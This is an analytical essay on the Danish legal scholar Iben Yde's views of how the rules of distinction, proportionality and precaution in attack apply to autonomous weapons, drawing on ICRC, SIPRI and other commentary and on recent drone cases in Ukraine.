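# Iben Yde on distinction, proportionality and precaution in autonomous targeting

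## Does Yde think autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves?

Iben Yde, a Danish scholar of international law, holds that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, but that many uses of them would be, at least without people in control. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects targets and uses force against them without human intervention. No treaty in international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, explicitly bans or limits autonomy in weapons, so lawyers disagree about how the general rules on attack apply.

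Yde earned a doctorate at Aarhus University with a 2016 dissertation on weapons with autonomous attack capabilities, and worked as a military legal adviser at Defence Command Denmark. She then taught and did research at the Royal Danish Defence College, where she came to lead the Center for Operational International Law. According to the Danish Red Cross (2024), she has served on three international missions and has represented Denmark in the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. By November 2024 she had moved to Rethink Advisory and was advising public and private bodies on artificial intelligence, mainly in the military and security sectors. Her main work since the dissertation is *Autonome våbensystemer i danske våbenscreeninger* (2021), a peer-reviewed report whose title means "Autonomous weapon systems in Danish weapons reviews". A weapons review is the legal check that states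 must carry out on a new weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The protocol is a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that codifies the rules on attack.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Yde calls a weapon autonomous only if, once activated, it chooses a target and uses force against it without human involvement. A vehicle that finds its own way across a battlefield but waits for a person to pick the target does not qualify. A weapon can still be autonomous even though people wrote its software and switched it on, since they do that with every such system. Yde bases the definition on choosing a target and using force because those are exactly the functions that the rules on attack concern.

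The definition still covers many different kinds of machine, so Yde measures autonomy in two ways, a pairing she credits to her dissertation. Autonomy in command and control is how far the weapon acts without a person approving or supervising the attack. Military writers often describe this in terms of a loop. A person "in the loop" must approve an attack before it happens, a person "on the loop" watches and can interrupt it, and with a person "out of the loop" the weapon runs unsupervised. Autonomy in decision-making is how complex and independent the weapon's decision process is.

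The landmine shows why a single measure of autonomy is not enough. No one approves or supervises the explosion of a pressure-triggered mine, so its autonomy in command and control is about as high as it can be. Yet its decision process is trivial, since the mine explodes under enough pressure, say from an armoured vehicle, and otherwise does nothing. The Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships at close range, is more sophisticated. Its software decides whether to fire by applying fixed if-then rules to such things as the speed and angle of an incoming object. The system has several options, but its designers set all of them in advance, and anyone who knows the rules can predict the output.

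Yde places automation and autonomy on a sliding scale with no sharp boundaries, following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who regards autonomy as an advanced form of automation. A system near the top of the scale would receive a broad aim, such as control of the air over a defined area, and work out on its own how to achieve it. In 2021 Yde judged that even the most advanced weapons then in use had fairly low autonomy in decision-making.

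Weapons have advanced since then, though perhaps not very far along that scale. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described a test, held two years earlier, of fully autonomous drones instructed to destroy anything in a given area. By Yde's measures, these drones had very high autonomy in command and control. But because they were told to destroy anything, they had little need to discriminate between objects, and in this respect they look more like the mine than like a machine that searches for lawful targets.

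As a rule of thumb, Yde expects legal problems to grow with the two kinds of autonomy combined. She also attributes much of the disagreement among lawyers to loose definitions. Lawyers using the same words may be thinking of missile defences, for which the law is fairly easy to satisfy, or of a robot hunting insurgents through a town, for which it is harder.

### The rules on attack

Additional Protocol I contains three rules that an attacker must respect. Distinction, in Article 48, requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A military objective is an object that a party may lawfully attack because it contributes militarily and destroying it offers an advantage. Proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), forbids an attack whose expected incidental harm would be excessive compared with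 the expected concrete and direct military advantage. Incidental harm, or collateral damage, is unintended death or injury to civilians, or damage to civilian objects. Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan and carry out an attack to verify targets, reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful.

Not every civilian death is a breach of the law. As Yde points out, the rules are based on the premise that losses in war are unavoidable. They apply to attacks, meaning particular uses of force at particular times and places. Whether an attack is lawful is a separate question from whether a type of weapon is lawful, and most of Yde's case depends on treating them separately.

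### Unlawful weapon, unlawful use

Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a given treaty, prohibits three general kinds of weapon: those that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, those that do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, and indiscriminate weapons, which nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The first two prohibitions concern what a munition does when it hits, and a bullet makes the same wound whether a soldier or a computer fired it. Yde therefore expects the ban on indiscriminate weapons to matter most for autonomous systems, because it concerns aim and the recognition of lawful targets.

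That ban covers a weapon only if its particular characteristics make it impossible to use in keeping with distinction under any circumstances. If a machine cannot tell a fighter from a civilian, attacking a village with it is unlawful, but attacking a warship with it may still be lawful. To condemn autonomous weapons as a class, one would have to show that no member of the class, including missile defences, has any lawful use.

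Article 36 allows for the distinction, since it requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. From the Danish rules on weapons reviews, Yde derives three possible results. A weapon may be lawful, unlawful in every case, or conditionally lawful, which means that the armed forces may use it if they observe stated restrictions. One of her examples is a system whose manufacturer says that it cannot distinguish clearly enough between categories of people. She concludes that nobody may use it against people unless a human operator first approves the attack, not that the weapon is illegal.

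Danish practice, as Yde describes it, seems to prevent a manufacturer from defending a robot built for street fighting by pointing out that it would be harmless to civilians in an empty desert. If a single lawful use is enough, that defence could succeed, and almost any weapon might pass review. But Danish reviewers judge a weapon by its design purpose and its ordinary, intended use, and Yde's checklist for them includes whether the weapon can be aimed at specific military objectives in that use. The robot would presumably have to meet that requirement in street fighting.

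Although Yde does not consider autonomous weapons unlawful in themselves, she said in an undated article about her dissertation in Aarhus University's *Researcher* that their use "will be illegal in a number of situations". This was because the technology of the time could not meet the rules on selecting and engaging targets, which call for judgements that machines make badly. For that reason, she said, the law currently requires human control over autonomous weapons.

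GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, argues that the autonomous weapons now used in the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan do not reliably distinguish fighters from civilians in crowded cities, and that using them there breaches Articles 48 and 51. If GIGA is right about their reliability, Yde's argument also implies that those attacks are unlawful, but not that the weapons are unlawful in themselves, because GIGA's claim is about their use in cities.

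### The case that they are already illegal

Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control take a harder line. According to Aarhus University, they argue that such weapons are illegal partly because the law requires humans, not robots, to control the selection of targets. They also make a moral argument that handing a robot the decision to kill is incompatible with human dignity. Better sensors would not answer this objection, because even a machine that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would kill people without any person having decided that they should die.

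Yde accepts that there are valid moral and political arguments against autonomous weapons, but she denies that these provide a legal basis for declaring the weapons illegal under current law. She writes that the debate often becomes "a muddled mishmash between politics, law, morality and ethics", and she would rather discuss the circumstances and limits under which their use is acceptable.

The critics' legal argument is stronger than this reply suggests. In the Danish article *Den analoge folkeret udfordres af digital cyberkrig* (Schack and Yde 2019), Yde and the legal scholar Marc Schack trace the central difficulty to the people who drafted the rules, who assumed that a human being steers every weapon. Critics infer that a weapon that by definition excludes human judgement is incompatible with the basic principles of the law. But the drafters assumed an operator without requiring one,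 so they neither prohibited nor approved weapons that have none. Schack and Yde regard the argument over "lawful or unlawful" as less fruitful than asking what counts as effective and meaningful human control, since there is general agreement that every use of these weapons needs some.

Critics also appeal to accountability. In a 2015 report that Yde discusses, Human Rights Watch argued that operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would all be likely to escape liability for war crimes involving autonomous weapons. Courts normally need proof of intent, and it is hard to prove that a commander intended what a machine did unprompted. Yde accepts that the existing liability mechanisms are probably not ideal. She replies that state responsibility and product liability may apply as well as criminal law, and that the UN expert group has agreed that legal duties remain with states and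 individuals. Even a large gap in liability also seems more like a reason to write better liability rules than evidence that nobody can aim the weapon at a military objective.

The dignity argument has one promising legal basis, the Martens clause, which first appeared in the preamble to an 1899 Hague convention and recurs in many weapons treaties. The clause refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. If these are independent sources of law, a weapon that offends the public conscience might be unlawful however accurate it is, and Human Rights Watch has repeatedly made similar arguments. Others read the clause as confirming only that customary law still binds states on matters that treaties don't cover.

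Yde treats the question as disputed. She notes that Denmark's military manual does not mention the clause in its account of weapons law, and infers that Denmark, like the United States and several legal experts, gives it no independent weight. Silence in a manual is rather weak evidence, and one state's opinion could not settle what the clause means. The clause therefore probably gives critics their best chance. On the stronger reading, they have a legal argument that Yde's point about aiming does not answer. Without that reading, they are left with a moral case for changing the law, which Yde thinks should always count when states consider whether a new type of weapon needs new rules.

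### Why Yde wants a political decision

Yde argues that existing law does not ban autonomous weapons in themselves, but that many uses of them would break it. In Yde's view, politicians therefore still need to act, by deciding which uses to allow and whether to adopt new rules.

She also thinks states should regulate autonomous weapons soon. She told Aarhus University that the longer they wait, the more the financial and political interests in these weapons grow and the harder regulation becomes to introduce. The arms industry has an obvious stake, and so do armed forces, which can avoid sending soldiers into danger and, in the long run, save a good deal on personnel. Technical progress adds to the pressure. She described it as almost unstoppable, and as fastest in the air and under water. Her argument is about timing and does not show that the rules should be strict. Yde adds that delay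 is a problem "if that's what you want", meaning regulation.

Yde also does not favour starting with a ban. A treaty that prohibits a kind of weapon needs a precise definition of it, and she doubts that states could agree on one for fully autonomous weapons. They can negotiate over the form and degree of human control without settling that definition.

Yde has not been optimistic about the outcome. In 2019, she and Schack wrote that states showed little willingness to compromise and that regulation was not imminent. Seven years later, GIGA still found no binding international law on the use of autonomous weapons and called the situation a regulatory vacuum. Yde would agree that a treaty is missing but would reject the word "vacuum". In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the established principles of humanitarian law apply to past, present and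 future weapons.

In *Autonome våbensystemer og kunstig intelligens i danske våbenscreeninger*, a short memo on the 2021 report, Yde describes the weapons review as increasingly important because there is no treaty on autonomous weapons. This safeguard relies on states to review their own weapons. The negotiators of Additional Protocol I could not agree on an international body to monitor new weapons, and Article 36 was the compromise. According to the memo, only a few states have set up systematic review procedures, and fewer still have published any details.

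## Can a machine tell lawful targets apart and weigh civilian harm?

In 2021 Yde argued that machines can sometimes tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, but that for now people have to weigh the civilian harm. Both tasks require measurement and judgement. The judgement often depends on a human feel for the situation, which she thought would be very hard, if not impossible, for a computer to supply. The difficulty in practice depends on what the weapon is meant to find and what else is nearby.

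### Why people are harder to classify than objects

Yde expects machines to do better with objects because many things that are military by nature have features that a sensor can detect, and those features more or less settle the legal question. A tank, for example, is recognizable by its appearance and is a military objective almost anywhere.

Outward features often don't show whether a person is a lawful target. When two regular armies fight, soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the armed forces, and their uniforms show that they do. But Yde wrote that wars of this kind were becoming rarer. Against other opponents, an attacker often has to judge people by their behaviour, since civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

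The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, illustrates the difficulty in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) with a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief remains protected if the motive is private gain, but soldiers may attack for as long as the theft lasts if the thief is helping the enemy. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. Soldiers can also gain protection within seconds by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight, but a soldier laying down a rifle may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it.

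Yde adds that the weaker side in a lopsided war often breaks the rules on purpose. Its fighters may go without uniforms, which hides them among civilians, or use civilians as human shields so that an attack on a lawful target would cause excessive harm. She notes that these tactics make it harder for human soldiers as well as computers to identify targets and weigh civilian harm, so the fair comparison is with a soldier in the same street, not a perfect observer.

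Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review, builds on that comparison. When fighters and civilians look alike and nobody is shooting, human soldiers can't tell them apart either, and the law expects them to hold their fire until someone joins the fighting. Wood thinks a machine could follow the same policy by checking whether a person is armed and where the weapon is pointing. It would miss lookouts and people who phone in mortar strikes or lay roadside bombs, but a cautious program would treat them as civilians. That would make the machine less useful, but it wouldn't make it unlawful. In response to the worry about surrender, Wood says that soldiers must express their intention to surrender clearly, so nobody has to infer it. Wood is right about the law, but the ICRC points out that even a white flag has no single agreed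 meaning, since some states take it as surrender and others as an offer to talk.

Yde's remark that wars between uniformed armies are becoming rarer soon looked outdated. Within a year of her report, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Both armies wear uniforms, which should make it easier than she assumed to tell combatants from civilians. But military objects have become harder to tell from civilian ones because, as Wood notes, both armies have run short of equipment and used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and mount assaults.

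### What "selecting" a target means

Some systems only compare what their sensors detect with a database of targets people have approved. Yde regards this as a fairly simple recognition task, because the machine does not have to work out whether the target is lawful. Other systems would search for targets nobody had approved, and would have to judge the status of each one. Lawyers say both kinds "select" targets.

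Developers usually train a recogniser on a large set of labelled pictures until it predicts the labels correctly. Yde points out that they still don't know which features it relies on. It may identify tanks correctly without anyone knowing whether it responds to the gun, the tracks or something in the background. If it relies on the tracks, it may mistake a bulldozer for a tank, and nobody may notice the problem until the weapon is in use.

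Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a working paper from the University of Exeter, shows that target selection is rarely a single choice. In NATO's targeting procedure, staff start with a large pool of candidates and narrow it in stages, using operational and legal criteria, until they approve a few for attack. An autonomous weapon is typically used near the end of this process. An operator might set it to search an area for enemy vehicles of a certain description.

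On a narrow reading, the machine selects the target because it finds the particular vehicle, but on a broader reading both the operator and the machine select it, because the operator chose the category. Sari argues that definitions should focus on who does which part. This seems more useful than arguing over what "select" means, and it exposes a gap in Yde's contrast between approved and unapproved targets, since people can approve either a particular bunker at known coordinates or a whole class of vehicle. If they approve a class, the machine's task stays simple only when belonging to that class is enough to make something a lawful target.

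Recognising an object as a tank is nearly always enough to identify it as a lawful target, but recognising a truck is not. The ICRC describes a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only during that use. A weapon programmed to strike trucks converted to military use might well hit similar ones full of fleeing civilians, even if it matched every truck to its description perfectly.

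### The same machine in two places

Yde also says that the more people and objects there are near a target, the harder it is to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and the greater the risk to civilians. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose a recogniser finds 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. On an open plain with 20 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, it flags an average of 19 tanks and 0.1 civilian vehicles. In a city with 20 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it flags an average of 19 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles. Civilian vehicles therefore make up about 0.5% of what it flags on the plain and just over half of what it flags in the city.

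The machine is the same in both places and just as likely to misjudge any given car, but the city has 200 times as many cars for it to misjudge. The developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% to bring the expected number of mistakes there down to one. The example probably overstates the machine's accuracy, since it assumes that smoke, heavy traffic and half-hidden vehicles don't change the error rates.

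A commander therefore can't judge from a recogniser's test score alone whether an attack would be lawful. The commander also needs to know roughly how many civilian objects the machine will scan, and whether anyone will check its results before it fires. If an operator has to approve each strike, 20 false alarms take up time and attention, but without that check the weapon attacks 20 civilian vehicles, or as many as its ammunition allows.

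### Can a machine weigh civilian harm?

Even when the weapon has found a real military objective, someone still has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Yde considers this judgment very difficult to code because the rule is vague and depends heavily on context. There is no generally accepted standard for how many losses are acceptable, and no formula for the military advantage of an attack. Denmark's military manual, as she reports it, accepts foreseeable incidental harm unless it is obviously out of proportion to the expected direct military advantage. Commanders can apply that wording as it stands, but coding it requires numerical values for both the harm and the advantage.

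Yde therefore leaves the weighing to people, except that states could decide in advance what civilian losses they would accept for individual targets and attacks, and program those limits into the weapon. The machine would then only have to forecast the civilian losses, compare the forecast with the limit, and attack if the forecast was lower.

This arrangement is weak because the limit stays fixed while the value of the target changes. For example, a commander might accept up to five civilian deaths in an attack on a bridge because an armoured column is due to cross it at noon. At eleven the column turns back. The weapon forecasts four deaths, which is within the limit, and destroys the bridge. It has worked as its designers intended, but four deaths are very probably excessive for a bridge that no enemy is about to use. The bridge may not even be a military objective any more. The ICRC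 explains that an object loses that status once destroying it no longer offers a definite military advantage.

The same thing can happen in a larger operation. The ICRC describes an army sending autonomous weapons against radars as part of an assault on an enemy's air defences. The army may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole assault. But if the assault has already succeeded or commanders have called it off, destroying one more radar may achieve much less than they expected when they set the limit.

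A rise in the target's value is less of a worry, since the weapon would only fail to carry out an attack that the law might have allowed. States could therefore reduce the danger by setting low limits on expected civilian harm. If the limit is zero and the forecast is sound, a fall in military value can't make the attack disproportionate, because there is no expected civilian harm to weigh. But the weapon would then be useless wherever civilians are likely to be at risk.

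Even with preset limits, the machine must still forecast how many civilians an attack would harm. This requires recognising people, which is the task Yde expects machines to have most trouble with. A limit on deaths would also be incomplete, because proportionality covers injuries and damage to civilian objects too. The ICRC also includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as those that follow damage to essential infrastructure. If a strike cuts the power to a hospital, most of the harm may occur far from the target and some time later.

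Yde's exception may be compatible with the ICRC's position that people must assess each attack in its specific context. The ICRC accepts that, with an autonomous weapon, people have to make this assessment before they activate it, because nobody intervenes afterwards. It requires them to make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it. A preset limit could meet this requirement if neither the target's value nor its surroundings were likely to change much while the weapon was active. Yde similarly thinks that people could probably determine a target's status and the expected harm in advance if the surroundings were static, but she cites the researcher Vincent Boulanin, who says that they seldom are.

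If a manufacturer builds a weapon to weigh civilian harm, Yde wants the weapons review to test whether it can do so in the conditions where the armed forces plan to use it. She also wants reviewers to test systems that only supply figures for a person to use in deciding. This is sensible, because even a careful officer may reach the same wrong answer as the machine if the forecast is bad.

### Does distinction apply to weapons or to their users?

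Wood thinks critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand what distinction requires. A rifle or a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and nobody expects it to. The duty falls on the people who use it. Poor target recognition restricts where they may use a machine, but does not make the machine unlawful. So far, Yde agrees almost completely.

Wood then goes much further and imagines an attack on a command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work in the building with soldiers, and Wood assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that using the drone would be lawful and that choosing the bomb would be illegal, since attackers must take feasible steps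 to reduce civilian harm.

An obvious objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner because the cleaner happens to be in the building, while the drone selects the cleaner and shoots. Wood replies that a machine cannot attack anyone, because it only executes a process. For Wood, the attack is the commander's decision to send the drone against the building, which is a military objective. The ICRC instead treats each instance in which a weapon selects and engages a person or object as a separate attack, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. Under the ICRC's view, the commander has launched several attacks that strike only civilians, and knew beforehand that this was likely.

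The disagreement matters for the city in the recogniser example, which has 19 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to use a weapon against military vehicles where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Wood would allow the attack if destroying the tanks were important enough, no more discriminate weapon were available and the civilian harm were not excessive.

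Wood is persuasive about the choice between the bomb and the drone. If the law permits the bomb, it would be strange for it to forbid a weapon that kills fewer of the same people. But the argument seems to justify too much. A drone that shot everyone in the building would kill no more civilians than the bomb, so by Wood's reasoning it would apparently comply with distinction just as well. Yde's position doesn't lead to that conclusion so easily. She holds that when a weapon takes over sorting civilians from fighters, reviewers must check that it sorts them well enough. That requirement would make little sense if distinction had nothing to do with what the machine does after launch. The example also doesn't show that a machine can weigh civilian harm. Wood supplies the limit of 20 deaths, so a person has already done the part of the weighing that Yde reserves for people.

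### What has changed since 2021

Later evidence can test two of Yde's claims about technology. She described the most advanced weapons then in use as automated rather than autonomous. She also warned that advances in artificial intelligence might give computers something like human judgement and make the legal difficulties obsolete.

Her description still fits most of what armies use. The ICRC reports that they typically aim autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and with a supervising operator who can step in. It also sees a trend towards using them against more kinds of target and under looser conditions. In a recent case, a Russian drone struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental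 Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system.

Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) is the Russian news outlet's detailed summary of the original New York Times report, which relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of others of the same type, the Molniya. They found cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its computer was unencrypted and held images of the terrain, and the experts said that its code showed which kinds of target it had learned to recognise. The newspaper's reporters saw two wrecked drones and photographed the computers inside, but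 the article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people.

From this, the investigators inferred that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as the petrol station, and that the drone then chose its final target there, perhaps propane tanks, on its own. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering at the end. It is much weaker evidence of what the drone had picked out, if anything. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), which also relays the newspaper's account, the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering fragments.

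The deaths are therefore poor evidence that the machine misidentified civilians. A perfect recogniser would have found a propane tank at the petrol station, but the tank's shape does not show whether the station was supplying an army or how many people were standing beside it. According to the investigators, the operator chose the station, so a human made the most important legal judgement. If that judgement was wrong, better recognition would only have made the drone more likely to hit the tank.

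Such a drone would rank high on Yde's scale of autonomy in command and control. Its decision process still looks narrow, because it searches for kinds of object that people trained it to find. But "automated" fits it less well, because a trained recogniser has no readable rules like those of the Phalanx. For now these drones are exceptions. Meduza reports that both sides are testing them, and that until now the war's large-scale use of machine vision had been to lock onto targets an operator had already chosen.

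Yde's warning about artificial intelligence has come true only in part. Wood writes that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform and reliably recognise gestures of surrender, and that some weapons can already recognise surrender. This would remove part of the difficulty of identifying which people are lawful targets, but Wood gives no error rates and cites works from 2016 and 2020 for uniform recognition. The abilities of the best AI are also a poor guide to those of a drone because, as Sari points out, a weapon carries far less processing power than a headquarters has. Sari expects weapons to keep to narrow tasks, such as matching objects to a profile, for the foreseeable future. The computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost a few hundred dollars each.

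Better hardware will probably help with distinction before it helps much with proportionality. A more capable machine could count the civilians near a target more accurately, but it would still have no agreed scale for deciding how many deaths were too many. Yde accepts that much of her objection would disappear if machines learned to make that judgement as well as people do. The ICRC would still object, because it holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, however good the machine becomes.

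## What must be checked before and during an attack, and how sure must the user be?

Yde reads the law as requiring anyone who launches an autonomous weapon to keep checking the attack until the weapon strikes, or to have good reason to believe that nothing important will change before then. The user must know the weapon well enough to trust it at the time and place of the attack, but does not have to be certain that every target will be lawful.

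### Verifying the target and stopping the attack

*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, summarises the main duties in Article 57. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must cancel or suspend the attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

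Yde finds it hard to say whether autonomous weapons have a general problem with most precautions, because these depend so heavily on the particular attack. She makes an exception for the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. A soldier can lower a rifle when a child steps into view, but an autonomous weapon strikes after its user has decided, when the user may no longer be watching. Yde infers that either the weapon must detect relevant changes and adjust the attack itself, or someone must monitor the attack throughout and be able to step in. In 2021 she thought it hardly realistic for a weapon to handle changes that affect a target's status or the weighing of civilian harm, so in practice someone would have to monitor the attack.

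Yde accepts an unsupervised attack only if it meets two conditions, and she expects few attacks to meet both. There must be no risk that the situation in the target area will change between activation and engagement, and the weapon must be able to identify targets with sufficient certainty. Both are necessary because a weapon that identifies tanks perfectly might still destroy one just after a bus full of refugees had stopped beside it, and a weapon that confuses tanks with tractors could hit the wrong target even if nothing in the area had changed.

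Read literally, "no risk" would exclude almost everything, since a fishing boat may turn up even in the open sea. Yde probably means something less strict, because elsewhere she describes a static environment as one with no changes or very few, insignificant ones. The ICRC requires users to account for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes, which is easier to apply. It took this position in October 2025 and kept it when it reissued the paper in 2026. But the ICRC is stricter than Yde in that it doesn't treat the prospect of supervision as a substitute for assessing every possible strike in advance.

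Armies have long used weapons that they can't call back, such as artillery shells, and the law does not forbid artillery. The words "becomes apparent" also suggest that attackers must act on what they learn but need not be able to learn everything. Bruun and colleagues report that several states read the duty as requiring real-time human involvement. Germany, however, has argued that people need not exercise physical control at all times if they have sufficient assurance that the weapon will act foreseeably and lawfully.

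The comparison with artillery gives Germany only limited support. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, at a place the gunners chose. A drone that searches for an hour leaves far more time for circumstances to change, and its user doesn't know which object it will strike. Yde's first condition could be read as requiring that an unsupervised attack leave about as little opportunity for circumstances to change as a shell does.

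### A remote site and an abandoned headquarters

Yde gives two examples of attacks that are lawful when people plan them but may be unlawful by the time the weapon strikes.

In one scenario, planners choose a remote military site because they expect no harm to civilians, and then civilians appear close by. The site is still a military objective, so the problem is proportionality. Someone has to notice the civilians, estimate the harm again and compare it with the value of destroying the site. If the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. If not, the attack may still be lawful. But because the site is fixed, waiting for the civilians to leave would often be a feasible way to spare them, and when it is, the attacker should wait.

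In the other case, rebels use a civilian building as their operational headquarters, which makes it a military objective. Between planning and attack, they move to a better location. The building is then no longer a military objective, so the problem is distinction, and no proportionality assessment is needed. The attacker must cancel the attack once the move becomes apparent, even if the building is empty. The duty to verify matters here too, since planners who last checked the building a week ago have probably not done everything feasible.

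The headquarters is the harder case for a machine. A camera might pick up people walking near a remote site, but an abandoned headquarters can look the same as before, so a recogniser would still match it to the stored image. News of the move is more likely to come from an informant or an intercepted message, so a person watching only the weapon's video feed could miss it too. The ICRC says that attackers must use information from all sources reasonably available to them, and keep collecting it during the attack where feasible. In the headquarters case, intelligence staff must therefore be able to reach the operator, and the operator must be able to reach the weapon.

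If the rebels left in secret and nobody could reasonably have found out, the attack would probably not breach the law, even though it destroyed a civilian building. Yde describes verification as a duty of due diligence, which concerns the attacker's effort and not the result. An attacker who could have watched the building and chose not to has not done everything feasible, even if the rebels' departure never "becomes apparent" to the attacker.

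### How much doubt the law allows

The rules on attack do not require complete information, which nobody has in war, but Yde argues that they indirectly limit how much uncertainty is acceptable. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Yde explains that under these rules the attacker needs reasonable grounds for believing that the target is a combatant or a military objective, and must judge this in good faith on the information available at the time.

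The earlier example of the recogniser shows how the rules might apply to a machine. On the plain, nearly every vehicle it flagged was a tank, but in the city, just over half were civilian. A user who knew this could hardly have reasonable grounds for letting the weapon fire there unchecked, even if its output showed high confidence.

The law is vague between those extremes. Bruun and colleagues cite the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, which tells commanders to seek more information even if their doubt is slight. A pilot can ask for a second look, but an unsupervised weapon would need instructions to look again or hold its fire. Some states and experts say the user must be "reasonably certain" or have "sufficient assurance" about the effects, but neither phrase gives a programmer a threshold.

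Yde applies good faith and due care to autonomous weapons by requiring the operator to know the system well enough to feel convinced that it can identify and attack lawful targets with sufficient certainty in the actual circumstances. Conviction alone would be a poor test, since people can be sincerely wrong about machines they trust, so the test must rely heavily on due care.

At a 2022 workshop that Yde attended and Bruun and colleagues drew on, experts discussed what the user should know. This included the kinds of people and objects the weapon could strike, what would trigger a strike, how the surroundings might affect the weapon, how and when the user could intervene, and the risk of malfunction and mistaken identity. Several participants thought it unrealistic to demand that users have deep technical knowledge of the programming.

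Learning systems make it harder to acquire this knowledge. Yde calls autonomous weapons unpredictable partly because they react to surroundings that the operator doesn't know in detail when activating them. A trained network is even harder to predict because, unlike the Phalanx, it has no readable rules. An operator may know that the network recognised tanks in trials but not whether it will still recognise them in snow or with new camouflage.

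The ICRC takes a stricter view than Yde and wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable weapons. It says that using a weapon is like firing blind if the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects, and that weapons with machine learning are likely to have unpredictable effects. Yde had already rejected a similar argument by Netta Goussac, later one of Bruun's co-authors. As long as tests can show how a system behaves in different situations, Yde sees little legal basis for saying that opacity makes a proper legal assessment impossible.

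Yde seems right about explanation, because the rules on attack depend on what the attacker can expect to happen, and people can often predict what a machine will do without being able to explain it. The ICRC has a stronger case against weapons that keep learning after activation, because the machine in use is no longer quite the one that people tested. According to King's College London, a House of Lords committee told the British government to demonstrate that its reviews are effective, and singled out weapons that keep learning after deployment.

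### How reliable the weapon must be

Yde uses "reliability" to mean a weapon's ability to work consistently as intended, without errors or unintended consequences, in its ordinary use. International law sets no maximum failure rate. Yde agrees with the legal writers Farrant and Ford that no system is perfectly reliable, so the law gives no basis for demanding zero errors. They also think no single figure could suit every weapon.

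Some errors don't matter legally, because they only make the weapon less effective. The recogniser's failure to identify 5% of tanks is an error of this kind. But it also mistook 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, and that error rate does matter legally.

Yde mainly judges an autonomous weapon against the weapon it would replace. If the new weapon is much worse at recognising targets in comparable situations, she thinks it would be hard to call it reliable enough. A fair comparison has to include the people involved. An older missile may have no target recognition because a pilot picks each target, so the new weapon has to be compared with the missile and the pilot together.

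Yde would demand high reliability from weapons used against people, because errors may be fatal, and accept slightly less from weapons meant for objects. This contrast is too rough, because a weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier is attacking an object and may kill 40 people. Yde also says that tolerance for errors should fall as their consequences get worse, which fits the bus example better. She would be stricter still with unsupervised weapons, since a supervisor can interrupt an attack when something goes wrong. Being more lenient with supervised weapons makes sense only if the supervisor has enough time and information to interrupt the attack.

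Tolerating some errors doesn't make all of them accidents. Bruun and colleagues find broad agreement that an incident does not violate the law if nobody intended or foresaw the error and the attackers took due care. But a known error rate makes errors foreseeable. An army that used the recogniser in the city could foresee about 20 mistakes, even though it couldn't foresee which cars the recogniser would flag.

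### Can military advantage make up for lower reliability?

Yde suggests that a new weapon might be acceptable despite being less reliable than the alternatives if it offers weighty military advantages that they lack. For example, it might operate behind enemy lines without risking the attacker's own troops, or attack where no communication link works.

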